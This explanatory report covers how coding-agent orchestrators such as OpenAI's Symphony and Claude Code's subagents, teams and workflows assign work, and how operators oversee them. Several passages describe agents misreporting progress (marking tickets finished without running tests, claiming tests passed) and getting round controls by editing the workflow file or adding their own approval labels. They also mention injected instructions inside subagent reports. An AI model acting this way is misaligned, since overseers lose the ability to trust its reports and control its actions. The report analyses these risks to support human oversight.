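# Orchestrating Many Coding Agents: How Systems Such as OpenAI's Symphony Assign Work, and How People Oversee It

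## What orchestration systems do and what their overseers need to know

An orchestration system for coding agents is software that assigns programming tasks to many AI agents at once, keeps the agents running and returns their work to people for review. OpenAI's Symphony, released in April 2026, reads a software team's list of open tasks and runs one agent for each task. The orchestrator is the part of the system that decides which agent works on what, and starts and stops the agents. The operator is the person or team that runs the orchestrator and answers for what its agents do. Other people, such as a security team or an outside auditor, may need to check on the operator.

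### How one coding agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. A coding agent is a language model running in a loop, with software around it that opens files and runs programs. Developers call this software the harness. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the harness includes the tools, the memory, the limits on what the agent may do, and the sandbox, a closed-off environment where code can run without affecting the rest of the computer.

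The loop starts when the harness sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for a single action such as reading a file or running a command. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model sees next. The model then makes another tool call, and the cycle repeats. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its coding agent Codex, the cycle ends when the model stops making tool calls and writes a message to the user. Everything from the user's input to that message is one turn. The message may report finished work or ask a question, but often the main output is the code that the agent changed during the turn. A session is one continuous run of one agent and can include many turns. The stored record of a session is its transcript.

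*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research, describes a job of this kind using an imaginary developer named Amelia, who maintains a program that imports data and wants it to retry when something fails. An agent given this job would search the code, find the part that fetches records, rewrite it and test it. In the study's example, the agent then stops to ask whether the program should abandon the whole import or skip the record and continue once the last retry has failed. If Amelia types "skip it", a new turn begins and the agent goes back to work. Her answer matters because a program that skips records will finish its imports but lose some of the data.

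### From a ticket to merged code

Software teams usually keep their tasks in an issue tracker, a shared board where each task is a ticket with a title, a description and a status such as "to do" or "in progress". Symphony reads a commercial tracker called Linear. Amelia's retry job is one ticket. A second ticket, for testing the retry behaviour, has to wait until the first job has set the limits to be tested.

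The agent works on its own copy of the code in a workspace, which is a separate directory or machine. When the change is ready, the agent or the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the team's main code and shows which lines would differ. Automated tests then run the new code and check whether it does what it should. For Amelia's ticket, one test might cut the connection and count how many times the program tries again. A person reads the change and either asks for corrections or approves it. Once it is approved, someone merges it into the main code, which everyone else builds on.

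Discarding the work before the merge has almost no consequences. The team can still reverse the change afterward, but by then the changed program may have run on real data.

### Why orchestration appeared

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organization who regularly ran several agent sessions side by side. They had usually started doing so because a single agent left them waiting. "I don't wanna wait sequentially for things to happen," one explained. Eight of the 14 typically ran three sessions at once. The most that any of them had ever run ranged from three to eight, except for one person who had given small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. Agents sat waiting on questions that nobody had noticed, and one participant could not remember what they had told the first agent by the time they returned to it.

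OpenAI's engineers reached the same limit. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, recall that most people could comfortably manage three to five sessions before switching between them became painful. Past that point, human attention became the bottleneck and productivity fell, even though the agents were fast. Engineers forgot which session was doing what, jumped between terminals to push agents along, and had to debug long tasks that had stalled halfway.

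Both ranges come from people at two AI companies describing their own habits, not from experiments, and half of the Microsoft interviewees were PhD interns. But the two groups report similar numbers and complaints, so three to five agents is a reasonable working figure for one person watching them directly.

OpenAI's solution was for engineers to stop watching the agents work. Agents would take tasks from the issue tracker, and engineers would look at the results. Kotliarskyi and colleagues acknowledge that engineers could then no longer keep steering an agent during a task, and that agents sometimes produced work that "completely missed the mark".

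By late 2026 most professional developers use coding agents, but orchestration looks like a minority practice. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. The most direct figure on orchestration comes from Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which surveyed about 1,100 people in late April. Of those describing their agent workflows, 69% used a single agent and 16% used several overlapping or coordinated agents. The 16% is only a rough guide to orchestration. The share is probably higher now, because Symphony was released that month and agent use in Stack Overflow's surveys had nearly doubled since the year before. But "overlapping or coordinated" could include a developer who just runs agents in two terminals.

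Agents' work overlaps much more often than that figure suggests, with or without an orchestrator. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) covers 2,807 repositories, where projects keep their code. In 40.2% of them, at least two pull requests from agents were open at the same time. The number of agents per team also varies widely. In Temporal's *The State of Development 2026* (2026), a survey of 554 people who already used agents, the median was five agents per team, but a few answers as high as 256 raised the mean to 10.7. When asked what held them back, 35.7% chose tracking state, which means knowing where each piece of work stands, and no answer was more common. Temporal sells software for this problem, which may have influenced its choice of questions, but the answer matches what the engineers at OpenAI and Microsoft described.

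### What an orchestrator coordinates

With one agent, the developer does the coordinating without thinking of it as a job. An orchestrator has to do it explicitly, and it has to keep hold of:

- the tasks themselves, so that every ready ticket gets an agent and no two agents do the same one;
- the dependencies between tasks. Amelia's test ticket waits for her retry ticket, and two other tickets in the Microsoft example change the same file, so they run one after the other;
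- the workspaces, so that one agent's half-finished edits do not land in another agent's copy of the code;
- the computing slots, meaning how many agents may run at once, since the operator pays for every one of them;
- the retries, which cover what happens when an agent crashes or stalls, and how long to wait before the next attempt;
- the credentials that let agents into other services. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* describes how Symphony lets agents send requests to the issue tracker while keeping the tracker's access token away from them;
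- the hand-offs to people, for instance by moving a ticket to a status called "Human Review" when the agent has done its part.

Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*, say the orchestration layer should also enforce an organization's policies and check agents' results before anything else relies on them. All three work for a company in the industry, and they are describing what such a system should contain. Symphony's designers describe only a scheduler, and they leave the choice of approvals and sandboxing to whoever sets it up. An auditor who hears that a team "has an orchestrator" therefore knows that something assigns the work, but still has to ask whether anything limits what the agents may do.

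### Four questions about any action

An overseer should be able to pick any action by any agent and answer four questions about it:

1. What did the agent do?
2. Which agent did it?
3. On whose authority did the agent act?
4. Can anyone still stop the action, or undo it?

Authority is more than technical permission. An agent may have a password that lets it delete a database even though nobody with the right to decide wanted it deleted. To find out whether an action was authorized, an overseer has to trace it to a person who asked for it or who knowingly left the choice to the agent.

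Suppose a customer finds 200 records missing from an import a month after Amelia's change goes in. If Amelia ran one session and watched it, she can find and fix the problem quickly. She scrolls up through the transcript and finds the edit that makes the program skip a record after the last retry. She knows which agent made the edit because only one was running, and she knows she approved it because the agent asked and she typed "skip it". If she had changed her mind at the time, she could have interrupted the agent in the same window. Now she can reverse the change and run the import again. She didn't need to set up any special records for this because she was watching the session.

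If the same ticket goes through an orchestrator running fifty sessions, only as many as ten engineers would have with five each, nobody watches the session. The transcript may well exist, but the edit is a few lines among everything that fifty agents changed that day. The agent may not ask its question either. If it was instructed to work unattended, it may choose "skip" itself, without any person knowing there was a choice to make.

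Finding the right agent is also harder. One agent wrote the retry code, but another may have changed the same lines while resolving a conflict with a different pull request, and a third may have edited them again in response to a reviewer's comment. If all fifty agents share one account, the code's history lists the same author for every change.

As for authority, a product manager may have written the ticket and asked for retries but said nothing about discarding data, or an agent may have written it. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that their agents file new tickets when they notice possible improvements outside their current task, and that other agents pick up many of these. OpenAI's engineers can evaluate and schedule such tickets before agents pick them up, but an overseer would still want evidence that someone had done so for this one.

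To stop an agent, an operator may need to change the status of its ticket as well as kill its process. Symphony restarts agents that crash, so if the ticket's status stays the same, a replacement may soon start on the same task. Undoing the agent's change can also cause problems. The second ticket has now gone through too, and its tests expect the program to skip records, so reversing the first change makes them fail.

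These questions can still be answered, but how much work that takes depends on what the operator set up beforehand. After the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, it took an investigation to establish what roughly 1,200 agents had done.

A better view of the agents helps with only part of this. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which sessions are running, which have finished and which need an answer, and tested it with 16 developers. With the dashboard, the developers completed tickets at a 63% higher rate and, on average, supervised one more agent at peak. They also reported spending less effort on tracking and switching contexts less. But they did not feel significantly more in control or think they could redirect agents significantly more effectively. The tasks were short and the group was small, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. The participants still lacked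 detail about the code itself. A coloured card on the dashboard could show them that an agent had finished, but to judge or correct the work they had to go back to the session and read what the agent had done.

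## Choosing who hands out the work

Some person or program has to keep the plan, which lists the tasks, their order, and the agent assigned to each. Amelia kept it herself when she ran a single session. An operator with fifty agents can put the plan on a task board that people write, leave it to a lead agent, let a team of agents share a task list, or write it into a script. The operator can also pay a vendor to host the harness, but someone still has to choose where to keep the plan.

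The choice matters for oversight because the plan shows what each agent was supposed to do. If nobody can read the plan, an overseer has little to compare the agents' actions with. Most public detail about these arrangements comes from the manuals of OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The manuals are a good source for settings and limits but give no failure rates.

### A task board written by people

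With a task board, as in Symphony, people write the tickets and a scheduler starts an agent for each one that is ready. The scheduler is an ordinary program that doesn't use a model. Agents don't pick their own work, so the scheduler only has to track which tickets it has already assigned. The agents submit their finished work as pull requests.

The agents on a board don't normally communicate directly. If one discovers something the others need, they get it only when someone puts it in their tickets or merges it into the code.

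Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also lets a developer run several sessions at once, but without a scheduler to assign the work. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a screen called agent view, where a developer starts independent sessions in the background and sees which ones need an answer. Each session moves into its own copy of the code before it edits anything, and reports only to the developer. Because the developer assigns each task by hand, agent view helps more with watching several sessions than with handing out fifty tickets.

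### A lead agent that starts subagents

A lead agent can split up a job by itself. In Claude Code, the main agent, which the developer talks to, can give part of its work to a subagent. According to Anthropic, the main agent writes a message describing the task, and the subagent starts from that message with a fresh context (the text its model sees). The subagent usually also gets the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of the code, but not the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has read. If the developer said twenty minutes ago that the program must log every skipped record, the subagent gets that instruction only if the main agent passes it on. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

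Here the lead creates and assigns a task in one step, so no agent needs to claim it. The subagent normally works in the background and sends a final report when it is done. Its searches, failed attempts and test output stay in its own transcript, so they don't fill up the lead's context. By default, 20 subagents can run at once, and subagents can start their own, up to three layers below the main conversation. Claude Code doesn't limit the total number of subagents in a session.

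Each layer summarizes the one beneath it, so details can be lost on the way up. For example, a subagent might find a function that would behave differently after a change and decide how to handle it. It reports that decision to the subagent that started it, which tells the lead that all ten files are finished. The lead then tells Amelia that the job is complete. The decision is still recorded in a transcript, but Amelia has no reason to open it. By default, Claude Code deletes subagent transcripts after 30 days, about when the customer in the earlier example noticed the missing records.

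Subagents also can't stop to ask the user a question, because Claude Code removes the tool for that from every subagent except a fork. A subagent that ran into Amelia's skip-or-abandon question would have to guess, or end its work and put the question in its report.

A report may also contain text that the subagent copied from a file or web page, including instructions aimed at the lead. Claude Code scans reports for text that imitates its system messages and adds a warning when it finds any. The scan doesn't judge whether the text is malicious. Claude Code also labels each report as coming from a subagent and carrying no authority from the user.

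OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a similar arrangement for developers who build on OpenAI's models. The lead agent is called "/root", and a subagent might be called "/root/reviewer/tester", so its name shows which agent started it. By default, up to three subagents can be active at once, but there is no fixed limit on their total number or on the number of layers. OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends on the previous one or when the steps must follow a fixed order. A lead model may divide the same job differently each time it runs.

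Other harnesses differ in how much delegation they allow. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses. Aider runs a single agent by design, while Claude Code was the most elaborate because its agents can start other agents.

### A team with a shared task list

An agent team in Claude Code is a group of separate sessions, with one lead and several teammates. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how a task moves through the team:

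1. The lead adds the task to a shared list as "pending" and notes any other tasks that have to come first.
2. The lead assigns it, or a teammate with nothing to do takes the next task that is free and ready. Claude Code locks a file during the claim so that two teammates can't take the same task.
3. The teammate does the work and marks the task "completed". Claude Code then releases any tasks that were waiting for it.
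4. When the teammate has finished and stops, the lead automatically receives a notice with its final answer.

Teammates can also message each other directly by name. Each agent has a mailbox, which is a file on the developer's computer. A teammate that finds a problem can warn the rest without waiting for the lead to pass it on. Anthropic recommends teams for work that benefits from this, such as several agents testing rival explanations for a bug. It recommends a single session or subagents for edits to the same file or work with many dependencies. Teammates share one copy of the code, so two that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work.

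The shared list is reliable only if the agents keep it up to date. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed, which keeps the tasks that depend on them blocked. The lead may also start doing tasks itself instead of waiting, or decide that the team has finished when it hasn't.

Teams are experimental and off by default, but once a user turns them on, Claude Code can form one without being asked. The main agent sometimes names a subagent so it can message that subagent later. With teams on, a subagent it names in an interactive session usually starts as a teammate instead, and Claude Code doesn't ask the user to confirm. Subagents and teammates appear in the same panel, so the user may not notice the difference.

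An operator can define a type of subagent that always works in its own copy of the code, but turning on teams can undo this separation. Anthropic notes that the setting doesn't prevent a named subagent from becoming a teammate, which then works in the main session's directory. An operator who turned teams on for one debugging job could later find agents editing the same files when they were supposed to work in separate copies. The simplest protection is to turn teams off after the job that needed them.

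### A script that starts the agents

A dynamic workflow in Claude Code is a short JavaScript program that starts agents and collects their results. The main agent usually writes the script, and a separate part of Claude Code runs it in the background. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives an example that looks for missing login checks in every file in one part of a web application. The script asks one agent to list the files, starts an agent for each file with the same instruction, and returns what they found. The intermediate results stay in the script's variables, and the main agent receives only the final answer.

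Anthropic's *A harness for every task* calls this pattern fan-out-and-synthesize when an agent combines the results at the end. In another pattern, classify-and-act, one agent identifies the task's type and the script sends the task to a suitable agent.

A loop in the script creates the tasks and assigns them, so agents don't claim tasks themselves. An agent finishes by returning a result, and the script can require a particular format. When an agent hits an error it can't recover from, or the user stops it, the script gets an empty value instead. Anthropic's example removes the empty values before it returns the list. That keeps the output tidy, but the list doesn't show whether any files went unchecked. A safer script would also return the names of the files that produced no result.

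Claude Code runs up to 16 agents at once by default, or fewer on a small machine, and the user can raise the limit to 256. One run can start up to 1,000 agents in total. Its guidance to the main agent is to use fewer than ten agents unless the task needs more, and it shows a warning when a run schedules more than 25, but neither the guidance nor the warning prevents a larger run. If the user turns on a setting called ultracode, the main agent plans a workflow for every substantial task without being asked.

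A script can't pause for user input, so if a person has to approve the results of one stage before the next begins, each stage has to be its own workflow.

The largest example that Anthropic has publicized is a rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the developer Jarred Sumner used workflows that ran hundreds of agents in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. Eleven days after the first change, the new version had about 750,000 lines of code and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. Anthropic chose the example to advertise the feature, and the new version had not gone into production when the announcement appeared. Still, the example shows that a script can keep a very large job organized when good tests already exist, which isn't the case for many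 codebases.

### A hosted service

OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (September 2026) announced a service in which OpenAI runs the Codex harness for other companies. The customer chooses whether the agent's commands run on OpenAI's computers, a partner's or its own. The plan can be kept in the customer's application, which then acts like a scheduler and opens a session for each task, or with a main agent that is allowed to start subagents. The service is therefore a way to run the earlier arrangements, and the customer gives up some control over the machinery but does not have to maintain it.

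To create a task, the application opens a session, sets the model, instructions and tools, and sends a message. This message starts a turn, and a second message sent during the turn steers the work under way. If the customer allows subagents, up to six can run at once by default. OpenAI says they all share the main agent's files, so a customer who wants separate workspaces needs separate sessions.

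The application learns about progress from a stream of events. OpenAI warns that a session with nothing left to do hasn't necessarily succeeded, so the application has to check whether the turn completed, failed or was cancelled. Even a completed turn may include failed tool calls. If the connection drops, the stream doesn't repeat missed events, but the application can retrieve the saved messages and tool calls afterward.

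OpenAI stores the session's state between turns. As OpenAI's *Agents API* explains, the service can't keep data in a chosen region outside the United States and doesn't offer OpenAI's Zero Data Retention option, even to customers who run the commands on their own machines. An operator whose rules require either one can't use the service.

### What a person can see in each arrangement

A plan on a task board is the easiest to read. A product manager who has never used a terminal can see which jobs are waiting, running or under review. A script is more exact, since it contains the instructions and the rule for starting each agent, but the reader has to understand code. Claude Code saves the script of every run to a file, so an overseer can compare what two runs were set up to do. A team's task list is visible while the team works, and Claude Code keeps it on the computer for a time afterward.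 A lead agent may never write its plan down in one place, in which case an overseer has to piece it together from the lead's transcript and its messages to subagents.

Messages between agents are harder to follow. In an agent team, the developer can open any teammate's transcript during the session and message that teammate directly. But Claude Code deletes the directory that holds the agents' mailboxes when the session ends, so anyone who wants to read the messages later has to look for them in the transcripts.

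In OpenAI's hosted service, the events show that one agent created, messaged or interrupted another, but OpenAI says they can omit the message text. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* explains that every command belongs to a turn, whose record gives the subagent's ID, or no ID if the main agent did the work. A customer may therefore know which agent ran a command without having the message that led to it.

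Summaries lose detail in every arrangement where agents report to other agents. In a workflow, the user can open any agent and read its instructions, recent tool calls and result, but few people will do that for 400 agents. It helps to have every agent list the work it left undone and the choices it made that its instructions hadn't settled. A script can require both as fields in the result. A lead agent can ask its subagents for the same list, but it may still leave something out of its own summary.

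### Replacing a library in 200 files

Suppose Amelia's team wants to replace its program's date library, which is used in 200 files. Most of the edits are routine, but when a record has no time zone, the old library assumes local time and the new one assumes universal time. An agent that swaps the libraries without accounting for this will shift some records by several hours.

**With a task board**, Amelia writes one ticket to install the new library, 20 tickets that cover ten files each, and a last ticket to remove the old library. If she knows about the time zones, she can put the rule in the tickets before any agent starts. If she doesn't, one agent may discover the problem and mention it in its pull request while the other 19 carry on. She has to write 22 tickets, but the 20 pull requests for the files are small enough to read, and she can look up the purpose of each one in its ticket.

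**With a lead agent**, Amelia types one request. The lead finds the 200 files and gives ten each to twenty subagents, the default limit. If one of them reports the time zone problem, the lead can warn those still running and send the finished ones back to fix their files. This is the lead's main advantage, but it depends on a subagent reporting the problem. The lead also has to keep track of all 200 files in a growing conversation. When the conversation gets too long, Claude Code replaces the older parts with a summary, and the lead could lose track of which files are finished. Claude Code's "/batch" command makes the result easier to review by splitting a large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each of which works in its own copy of the code and opens its own pull request.

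**With a script**, one agent lists the files, 200 agents convert one file each in separate copies of the code, and another 200 check the results. That makes 401 agents, within the limit of 1,000. Anthropic suggests workflows for a 500-file migration, but this design would need 1,001 agents for that, one over the limit. The script keeps an accurate count and gives every file the same instruction and check, but it also repeats any mistake in the instruction 200 times. If the instruction doesn't mention time zones, the agents that check the files may also miss time-zone errors.

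Anthropic suggests trying a workflow on a single directory first to estimate the cost, and this trial could also reveal the time zone problem. Restarting a failed run can be expensive because Claude Code reuses saved results only up to the first agent that failed, then reruns every agent that started after it, including those that had finished.

For this job, a script is probably the best choice if someone tries it on one directory and reads those changes closely. A board would be better if several teams owned the files and each wanted to approve changes to its own. For 20 files, a lead agent would be enough. In each case, removing the old library at the end is a useful test, because any file that still depends on it should then fail to build or run.

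Operators can also combine the arrangements. An agent might get a one-line ticket from the board, such as "replace the date library", and start 20 subagents. The board would then show one ticket in progress while 21 agents were at work, so an overseer should ask whether the agents on a board can start others.

| Where the plan is | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Task board | Anyone on the team can read it, and each change has a ticket | People have to write the tickets, and agents don't learn from each other |
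| Lead agent | Quick to start, and the lead can change the plan as reports come in | The plan may exist only in a transcript, and summaries lose detail |
| Agent team | Agents can warn and question each other directly | Teammates share files, task statuses can be wrong, and teams can form unasked |
| Script | Handles hundreds of similar tasks in the same way, and the plan is saved as code | Repeats a bad instruction everywhere, and can't ask questions during a run |
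| Hosted service, with the plan in the customer's application or a lead agent | The vendor maintains the harness, and the customer can look up which agent ran a command | The vendor stores the session data, and some messages between agents may be missing |

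## How Symphony takes a ticket from open to human review

OpenAI has published the rules that Symphony's scheduler follows, so an operator or auditor can predict what will happen to a ticket, how long the scheduler will keep trying, and what will stop an agent.

### Where Symphony came from

Symphony grew out of an experiment in which a team at OpenAI stopped writing code by hand. Ryan Lopopolo (2026), an OpenAI engineer, described the first five months in a post also called *Harness engineering*. Codex wrote every line of an internal product, including its tests and documentation, and people at the company used the product daily. The team estimated that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have by hand, though nobody built a hand-written version to compare.

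The team then ran into the limit of three to five sessions per engineer. Kotliarskyi and colleagues recall that the first solution was a lead agent, a Codex session left running in a terminal, which checked Linear for new tasks and started a subagent for each one. This worked but wasn't particularly reliable, and in the version that OpenAI published, an ordinary scheduler hands out the tickets instead.

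### What OpenAI published

The core of Symphony is the *Symphony Service Specification*, a document of more than 2,000 lines that describes the program without tying it to a programming language. OpenAI suggests giving it to a coding agent and asking for a working version. Codex wrote OpenAI's own version in Elixir, a language with good support for running many processes at once. OpenAI then had Codex write versions in five other languages to find unclear passages in the specification.

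Each team adds a file called WORKFLOW.md to its code repository. The top of the file holds settings, such as which Linear project to read and how many agents to run. The rest is the prompt that every agent receives, with the details of its ticket filled in. Kotliarskyi and colleagues put their whole development routine into this file, including when to change a ticket's status and when to attach a video. The team had already followed this routine, but nobody had written it down.

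Symphony watches WORKFLOW.md and applies changes to future sessions without a restart. Agents already running may continue under the old instructions. The file is in the repository that the agents edit, so an agent's pull request could change the instructions and limits for every later agent once the change reaches the copy that Symphony reads. A team should have a person approve every change to the file.

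The Elixir program is a reference implementation, an example for others to learn from. Its README, *Symphony Elixir*, calls it "prototype software intended for evaluation only" and recommends building a hardened version from the specification. In the main README, OpenAI describes Symphony as an engineering preview for trusted environments. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't plan to maintain it as a product.

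Many people were still interested in Symphony. Its repository dates from February 2026, two months before OpenAI's announcement, and had more than 15,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) by late April. Star History's *openai/symphony* (2026) shows 23,400 stars in mid-May and no new code that week. The lack of new code fits OpenAI's stated plan, though one week is weak evidence. Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, also directs its customers to the public repository. The specification supports only Linear so far, so Atlassian tells them to ask Codex to generate a workflow file for Jira.

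A team that "runs Symphony" might therefore be running OpenAI's prototype, a modified copy, or a program that an agent wrote from the specification. The specification also exists in more than one version. In the text that OpenAI printed with its announcement, a run fails as soon as the agent asks a person for input. The fuller version lets the operator pass the question to someone instead. Under the announcement's version, Amelia's agent could never have got an answer about skipping records. An auditor should ask for the actual code and the workflow file rather than rely on the name.

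### What happens every 30 seconds

Symphony's central component, the orchestrator, keeps track of which tickets have agents. Other components read the workflow file, fetch tickets from Linear, prepare workspaces and run Codex. Symphony requires logs, but the dashboard is optional.

By default, the orchestrator makes a pass over the board every 30 seconds:

1. It reconciles, which means that it checks the running agents against the board. It ends sessions that have gone silent for too long and stops agents whose tickets are no longer active.
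2. It validates its settings. If the workflow file is unreadable or the Linear key is missing, for example, it starts no new agents in this pass.
3. It fetches the candidates, which are the project's tickets in an active status. The default active statuses are "Todo" and "In Progress".
4. It sorts them by priority, with unprioritized tickets last. Older tickets go first within each priority, and the ticket's identifier breaks any remaining tie.
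5. It dispatches agents to eligible tickets until it runs out of slots.
6. It reports the changes to the dashboard, if there is one.

Because reconciliation comes first, a mistake in the settings can prevent new work from starting but doesn't prevent the orchestrator from stopping work already under way. Sorting affects only waiting tickets. If ten agents are busy, an urgent ticket waits for one to finish, because the orchestrator has no rule for interrupting a less important job.

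To be eligible, a ticket has to meet all of these conditions:

- It has an internal ID, a readable identifier such as ABC-123, a title and a status.
- Its status is active.
- The orchestrator hasn't already claimed it.
- A slot is free, both overall and under any separate limit that the operator has set for tickets in that status.
- If its status is "Todo", every ticket that blocks it has reached a terminal status. The defaults are "Done", "Closed", "Duplicate" and "Cancelled" (in either spelling).

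OpenAI's engineers used the last rule when they upgraded React, a library for building web interfaces. They marked the upgrade as blocked by a move to Vite, a tool that prepares code for the browser, and the agents started the upgrade only after that move was complete.

The rule has two gaps. A cancelled ticket counts as finished, so if the engineers had cancelled the Vite migration, Symphony would have started the React upgrade without it. The rule also applies only to tickets in "Todo", so if someone drags a blocked ticket to "In Progress", perhaps to show that they are thinking about it, Symphony can assign an agent to it within 30 seconds.

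### Claims and workspaces

The orchestrator keeps its own state for each ticket, separate from the status on the board. A ticket starts as "Unclaimed" and becomes "Claimed" when the orchestrator dispatches it. A claimed ticket is either "Running" or "RetryQueued". While it is "RetryQueued", no agent is working on it and a timer is counting down to the next attempt. When the ticket stops being active, the orchestrator drops the claim and the ticket becomes "Released". The board can therefore show "In Progress" for a ticket that no agent is working on.

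The claim stops the orchestrator from starting two agents on one ticket. But it exists only in the program's memory, not on the board. If two engineers each start Symphony on the same project, neither copy can read the other's claims, so both could start an agent on the same ticket.

A restart also wipes the claims and the retry timers. Symphony then reads the board again and dispatches whatever is eligible, using the workspaces still on disk. A ticket that was in a five-minute retry delay after repeated failures may get a new agent straight away.

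Three rules protect the workspaces:

- The agent must start in its own ticket's directory.
- That directory must lie inside the main directory that the operator has set aside for workspaces.
- The directory's name may contain only letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores. Symphony replaces anything else with an underscore.

The second and third rules back each other up. On most computers, ".." means the directory one level up, so a ticket called "../payments" could otherwise send an agent into a different project. The third rule replaces the slash with an underscore, making the name harmless. It allows dots, so it would leave a ticket called ".." unchanged, but the second rule would reject it. Linear's own identifiers look like "ABC-123", so these cases matter mainly to operators who connect a different tracker.

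All three rules concern where an agent starts. They don't stop it from running commands that read or change files elsewhere, and the specification warns that they don't replace a sandbox.

### Ticket ABC-123

Suppose Amelia's team runs Symphony with the default settings, which allow ten agents to work at once. Ticket ABC-123 is a request for a download button on the import report. Nine agents are busy, so one slot is free.

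**9:00:10.** Amelia moves ABC-123 from "Backlog" to "Todo".

**At 9:00:30**, Symphony finds two eligible tickets on its next pass. ABC-123 has priority 2 and the other has none, so ABC-123 gets the slot. Symphony creates a directory named ABC-123, and a script from the workflow file copies the team's code into it. Scripts time out after 60 seconds by default, so a team with a very large repository may have to raise that limit. Codex then starts in the directory with the full prompt. It follows the workflow file and first moves the ticket to "In Progress" so the product manager can see that work has begun.

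**At 9:40**, the first turn ends. The agent has built the button but hasn't tested it. Symphony checks the ticket and, because it is still active, starts a second turn in the same session. This time it sends only a short instruction to continue, because the original prompt is already in the agent's context.

**9:50:10.** The agent starts a test that hangs, and Symphony receives no more events from it. The stall limit is five minutes.

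**9:55:30.** This is the first pass after the limit runs out. Symphony ends the session and sets a timer for ten seconds.

At **9:55:40**, a new agent starts in the same directory with the full prompt and a number showing that this is a retry. It can see the first agent's edits but not its conversation, so it won't have the reasons for those edits unless the first agent wrote them in a file or on the ticket. Atlassian recommends using a ticket's comments as a shared workpad for plans, progress and blockers, which would help the new agent here.

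**At 10:30,** the second agent opens a pull request, adds a comment with a video of the button working and moves the ticket to "Human Review". Its turn ends. Symphony detects that the ticket is no longer active, closes the session, checks again a second later and releases its claim on the ticket.

The run has succeeded even though the ticket isn't done. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, a reviewer may receive test results, feedback on the pull request, an analysis of the code's complexity and a walkthrough video. If Amelia wants changes, she can move the ticket back to "In Progress", and the next pass will start an agent in the same directory.

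The instructions in the workflow file should make the status change the agent's last step. "Human Review" is not an active status, so Symphony stops the agent immediately if a pass falls between the status change and the end of the turn. An agent that moved the ticket before writing its comment could be stopped before finishing the comment.

The stall limit measures how long an agent goes without sending an event, which is a rough sign of trouble. A slow test that produces no events for six minutes looks the same as a crash. An agent that keeps sending events never counts as stalled, even if it is repeating the same steps without making progress.

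### How long Symphony keeps trying

After a failure, Symphony waits before it starts another agent. With the default settings, the delay before retry number *n* is

min(10 seconds × 2^(*n* − 1), 300 seconds)

The delay doubles each time until it reaches five minutes:

| Retry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and later |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Delay | 10 s | 20 s | 40 s | 80 s | 160 s | 300 s |

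The sixth delay would be 320 seconds without the cap. Waiting longer each time gives a temporary fault, such as a network problem, a chance to clear, but it doesn't help with a permanent fault. If a required program is missing and every attempt fails immediately, Symphony will make about 290 attempts at the ticket in the first day.

A session that goes well can also keep one agent working on a ticket for almost 20 hours, since it may have 20 turns and each can take up to an hour. If the ticket is still active at the end, Symphony waits one second and looks for a free slot to start another session of up to 20 turns.

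The specification sets no maximum number of retries, sessions or hours for a ticket. Symphony counts the tokens (the units of text that vendors charge for) that agents use, but no rule stops an agent based on that count. Ten agents with constant work can run for a combined 240 hours a day.

The retry number doesn't reliably show how much effort a ticket has taken. It rises when no slot is free for a retry, even though no agent has run, and it returns to 1 after a session that ends normally. If an agent finishes its work but never moves the ticket, Symphony will start session after session, and each new agent will see the number 1. An instruction such as "give up after the fifth attempt" would then never take effect.

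An operator who wants to cap the number of sessions on a ticket has to add the cap. The workflow file can include a script that runs before each session, and if the script fails, Symphony doesn't start the agent. The script could count the earlier sessions on the ticket and fail after the third, for example. Symphony would still try again every five minutes, but these attempts would cost almost nothing because they would never reach the model. The script should store the count where the agent can't edit it. It wouldn't interrupt a session in progress, so an operator who finds 20 hours too long should also lower the number of turns.

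### The agents write on the board

Symphony's orchestrator only reads the board, which is the most important feature of its design for oversight. The agents change the tickets' statuses, write the comments and link the pull requests. In OpenAI's version, they do this through a tool that sends requests to Linear using Symphony's own credential.

The orchestrator therefore relies on the agent to report that its job is finished. If the agent doesn't change the status, or Linear rejects the change, Symphony continues work on a finished ticket and the team keeps paying for it. An agent can also mark work as finished too early, by moving a ticket to "Human Review" without running the tests, or straight to "Done". The orchestrator doesn't require tickets to pass through review, so the team has to enforce review before code is merged, for instance by requiring a person to approve every pull request.

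Agents can also start work by filing tickets. A ticket filed as "Backlog" waits for a person to look at it, while one filed as "Todo" may be picked up by another agent within 30 seconds. The orchestrator can't treat agents' tickets differently from people's, because none of the twelve fields in its record of a ticket shows who wrote it.

The specification suggests that operators filter tickets further, for example by label. A team could have Symphony dispatch only tickets labeled "approved". But an agent with general access to Linear could add the label itself, so the filter is useful only if the operator also restricts what the agents' Linear tool can change.

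Atlassian presents the ticket as the place where engineers can follow the plan and the updates without watching each session, but in this design the agent usually writes those updates. If a comment reports that all tests passed, a reviewer should check the test system's output. OpenAI's list of possible additions to Symphony includes having the orchestrator write comments and change statuses. A comment from the orchestrator that a session timed out twice would be better evidence than the agent's own account, because the orchestrator enforces the time limit.

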